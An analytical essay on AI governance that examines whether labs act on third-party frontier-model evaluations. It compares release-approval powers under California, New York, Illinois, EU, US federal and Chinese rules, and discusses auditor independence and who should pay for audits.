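An evaluation does not make anyone safer if the lab ignores it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, the researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the labs' own frameworks.

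Of the findings the researchers could assess, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

It would be a mistake to conclude that labs ignored 86% of the warnings. A lab may fix a fault quietly, or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. It may also have good reason to say nothing about a security weakness. If *f* is the share of findings that labs fixed and *a* is the share of those fixes that they publicly credited to the evaluator, the study observes only *f* × *a*, which was 25 out of 179, or 14%. Very different values of *f* fit that result:

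| Share of fixes that labs publicly credit | Share of findings they must have fixed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The table counts every public response as a fix, so the true share could be lower if some responses did not fix the problem. The study also leaves out findings that evaluators gave to a lab privately, so it does not credit labs for fixing those problems before release or show which of those findings they ignored.

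For 86% of the significant findings, someone who read the evaluation and searched the lab's publications could not have confirmed that the lab had done anything specific in response. Users need that information to decide whether to trust a model, and evaluators need it to decide what to test next. The hospital's auditor would be in the same position if she reported a missing delivery every month and never heard whether anyone had called the supplier.

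A lab can respond publicly to outside evaluators without much work. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it was testing what a malicious user might train the models to do. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. These were suggestions about method that OpenAI had requested, so they were easier to discuss in public than a dangerous fault. But the same format would suit most adverse findings, with a delay or a redaction where the details could help an attacker.

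The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance. Its researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

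## Who besides the lab can approve or stop a release?

Outside evaluators can publish a warning, but the lab can release the model anyway unless the law gives someone else the power to stop it. Governments have used three powers over AI developers: requiring reports, requiring audits and refusing releases. A reporting rule constrains how the lab keeps records and an audit adds an independent check, but only the power to refuse a release takes authorisation away from the lab.

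| Regime | What outsiders can do | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Require reports | The lab |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Require reports | The lab |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Require reports and, from 2028, a yearly audit | The lab |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Require reports and, for labs that signed the code, outside testing | The lab, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |
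| US federal government | Test models early if the lab agrees; it has also used export controls to stop access | Officially the lab |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Refuse a public launch | The regulator |

### Reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can comply without using outside evaluators, as long as they report that they used none.

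SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. This makes a lab's claims somewhat more credible, but the summaries need only cover assessments the lab carried out under its own framework. A lab that commits to few tests in its framework therefore has little to report. Leaving out an alarming result from another test might count as misleading, but the state's attorney general would first have to learn of the test.

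An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. Even under the prohibition, the lab would have judged the risk itself before release, and a court would have reviewed that judgment only afterwards.

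### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds as California's law, of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

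Under the Illinois act, the lab chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more specific about what an auditor may not sell to a client. The Illinois ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organisation, not to its individual staff. The audit report only has to disclose their conflicts.

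The auditor must have all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the lab has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the lab's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the lab has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power.

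Of the requirements in these state laws, the duty to assess internal controls comes closest to segregation of duties. An auditor could report, for example, that the same executive sets the launch date and signs off on the risk assessment. The auditor could recommend that the lab separate the two jobs, but the lab would not have to do so.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The lab itself makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them where it can. It also sends a redacted copy to state officials. The officials who enforce the act can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions are allowed, so they may never see everything the auditor wrote.

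Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A lab can be penalized for breaking its own framework as well as for skipping the audit. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Bad publicity from a critical audit would probably worry a lab more than the fine.

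### Why a compliance audit leaves the decision with the lab

The Illinois auditor checks whether the lab followed the law, much of which requires the lab to follow rules it wrote itself. The lab's framework has to describe how it reviews risks "as part of the decision to deploy", but the law doesn't set the level of risk at which the lab must not deploy.

Suppose a lab writes a framework that lets its chief executive release a model after reading the risk assessment and judging the remaining risk acceptable. If the assessment puts the chance of a serious attack at 10% and the chief executive accepts that risk and releases the model, the auditor could still find that the lab had followed its framework exactly. The audit would be like checking that the hospital's purchasing clerk had followed rules she wrote herself.

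A lab can also change its framework without anyone else's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A yearly audit will also usually come after the decision to release a model. If a lab releases a model in February and its auditor arrives the following January, the public will have been using the model for eleven months.

The audit should do more for the accuracy of the record. The auditor examines compliance with part of the act, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could have compared the private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the more reassuring public one. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might well have protected Anthropic, but the auditor would still have had a legal duty to check whether the public version was misleading. The law firm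 Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the act as a move from transparency to verification. That seems right, though neither gives the state power to refuse a release.

Illinois has one rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't let officials reject it because a model is dangerous.

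OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Copying the laws would extend reporting and perhaps audits to the whole country but leave the release decision with the labs.

### The EU's rule on outside evaluators

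The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Labs that signed the code's safety chapter agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A lab can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable model that has already been fully assessed. The second is when the lab searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the lab must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

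Both exceptions have sensible purposes. Repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of an old model would waste scarce experts' time, and a lab can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the lab makes the initial judgement about whether its model is similar to an older one, much as Boeing decided how to describe MCAS. The shortage of evaluators is also likely to be worst for the newest kinds of risk, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

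The code does not require the lab to get the evaluators' agreement or the European Commission's approval before a release. The Commission has stronger powers after a release. Since August 2026 it has been able to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal can work for a model that runs on the lab's own computers, but it can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

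### The US government's voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

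Under the framework, a lab can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends with the limited release to partners. The classified test covers only hacking, not biological weapons or the automation of AI research.

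Trump's order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

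About two weeks later the department exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July. On 26 June, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

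### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects when the public release happens. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for 19 days, a lab has good reason to treat a request as an order. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

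The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

In June and July the government stopped access to two models and delayed a third, which fits Conner's account better than the official's. Those events are weaker evidence of how the finished framework works. The administration completed it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers and whether labs can still share models with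 other governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government has since refused a release, or on what grounds it would.

The legal basis for the June letter is also uncertain. An analysis in Just Security identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein thought this authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An essay for the Harvard Law Review treated export rules as a strained fit, and noted that the administration had itself rescinded a 2025 rule that would have covered model weights.

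The government can apparently stop a release for now, but a court might take that power away if a lab sued. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create a general permit system, as a Just Security article on the executive order argues.

A drug company applying to the FDA knows what it has to prove and who will decide. A lab facing the federal review may not know the threshold or the reasons for a decision, and the executive order gives it no legally enforceable rights. Not knowing the threshold affects safety as well as fairness, because a lab needs to know the standard to design a model that meets it.

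### China's filing rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China has a clearer power to refuse a release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company can't open the service to the public until the Cyberspace Administration accepts the filing.

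Under a Chinese technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The developer can run the assessment itself or hire someone else, and regulators can also test the service. This arrangement moves authorisation to the state but leaves much of the recording to the developer.

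Most of the standard covers forbidden or harmful content, including political content, rather than a model's ability to hack or escape control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal test, so rules with this exemption would not have prevented it. The regulator is also responsible for censorship and can use the same approval to control what a model says about the government.

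### The government's own conflicts

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the US federal government is the labs' customer, writes their rules and controls access to federal business. An agency could score contract bids higher if the bidder has taken part in the voluntary review. Other suppliers would then want to show that their models had been through it, and the review could become compulsory in practice without any new law.

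A government that wants to use a model has a reason to approve it. The executive order directs officials to help agencies, hospitals and utilities get access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA decides which models the review covers, and it might also find such abilities useful in its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest over the Lake Erie reactor.

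Officials may also be biased against a lab they dislike. Anthropic was already in court with the administration when it received the June letter. After a contract dispute, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the government had ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both steps. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any such choke point will become a political tool for whoever is in office.

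No public evidence shows that the June order was retaliation, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), the order apparently followed an Amazon researcher's finding. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it stood to gain or lose from the order.

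These conflicts are a reason to divide the government's roles too. Tillipman suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, publish the standards and that accredited outside assessors run the tests. The NSA would supply classified threat information in a separate annex. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, but the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order.

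Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Dario Amodei, whose company lost access to its own products under the June order, had written a blog post earlier that month endorsing a government power to block releases. He wanted the power to be based on outside assessments, limited to four serious risks and subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

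### Delay and scarce expertise

Opponents of federal review worry most about falling behind China. The draft order originally allowed the government 90 days with a model, but this was shortened to 30 days after technology leaders objected.

A 30-day review can run alongside the lab's own work, so it may delay a release by less than 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical for hacking. A 30-day review that began with the announcement would have ended three days after the release. Some delay is also useful if a model is dangerous for hacking and trusted partners can use the time to find and fix flaws in their software.

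Wrong refusals are a more serious drawback. Suppose labs want to release 100 models, of which 5 are too dangerous. A reviewer catches 4 of the 5 but also wrongly holds up 10% of the other 95 for a month each. That is about 9.5 months of delay, or roughly 2.4 months for each dangerous model caught. The delay would be small compared with the harm prevented if the dangerous models could help someone attack a power grid, but large if they would only have embarrassed their makers. It also depends on the reviewer's expertise. A less skilled reviewer who made the same number of wrong refusals but caught only 1 of the 5 would cause 9.5 months of delay for one dangerous model caught.

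Tillipman notes that federal purchasing teams generally can't assess a frontier model themselves, and that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing it needs. Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028, and the EU's code already allows for a lab not finding any. A government could hire people from the labs, but like the FAA, it would struggle to keep their knowledge up to date. A review would need fewer experts if it concentrated on models that show a large new ability or fall into a lab's own highest risk category.

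### An inspector for AI auditors, and who should pay

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has no such body, so a lab there could hire a lenient auditor and nobody would routinely check the auditor's work. An inspector from such a body could reread a sample of the evidence, repeat some of the tests, and see what the lab had redacted. The body would also need more protection from the officials who set its budget than the PCAOB has.

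An inspector of auditors still couldn't stop a release, but a legislature could make releases conditional on an audit. A company generally can't sell shares to the US public without audited accounts, and a similar rule could require an accredited auditor's opinion before a lab releases a frontier model. The government would set the standard without choosing which company's model went ahead. Auditors would face much more pressure, though, because a negative opinion would hold up a product worth billions, and it would matter even more who paid them.

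Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to labs paying their own auditors, along with standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor. A compulsory levy is probably the easiest alternative to introduce. Illinois will already charge each large developer a share of the act's administrative costs. Legislators could extend that charge to cover audits and have a public body assign the auditors, much as the Gujarat experiment did. Labs would still fund the audits, but they could not reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

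Insurers could pay for the audits instead, and an insurer that would have to cover the damage has a reason to want a strict audit. But if its policy covers only $1 billion, it has little reason to pay for extra testing that would only reduce harm above that amount, even if the model could cause $50 billion of harm. Taxpayers could fund the audits, but the officials who set the budget would then have some influence over the auditors, and those officials may work for a government that is waiting to use the model.
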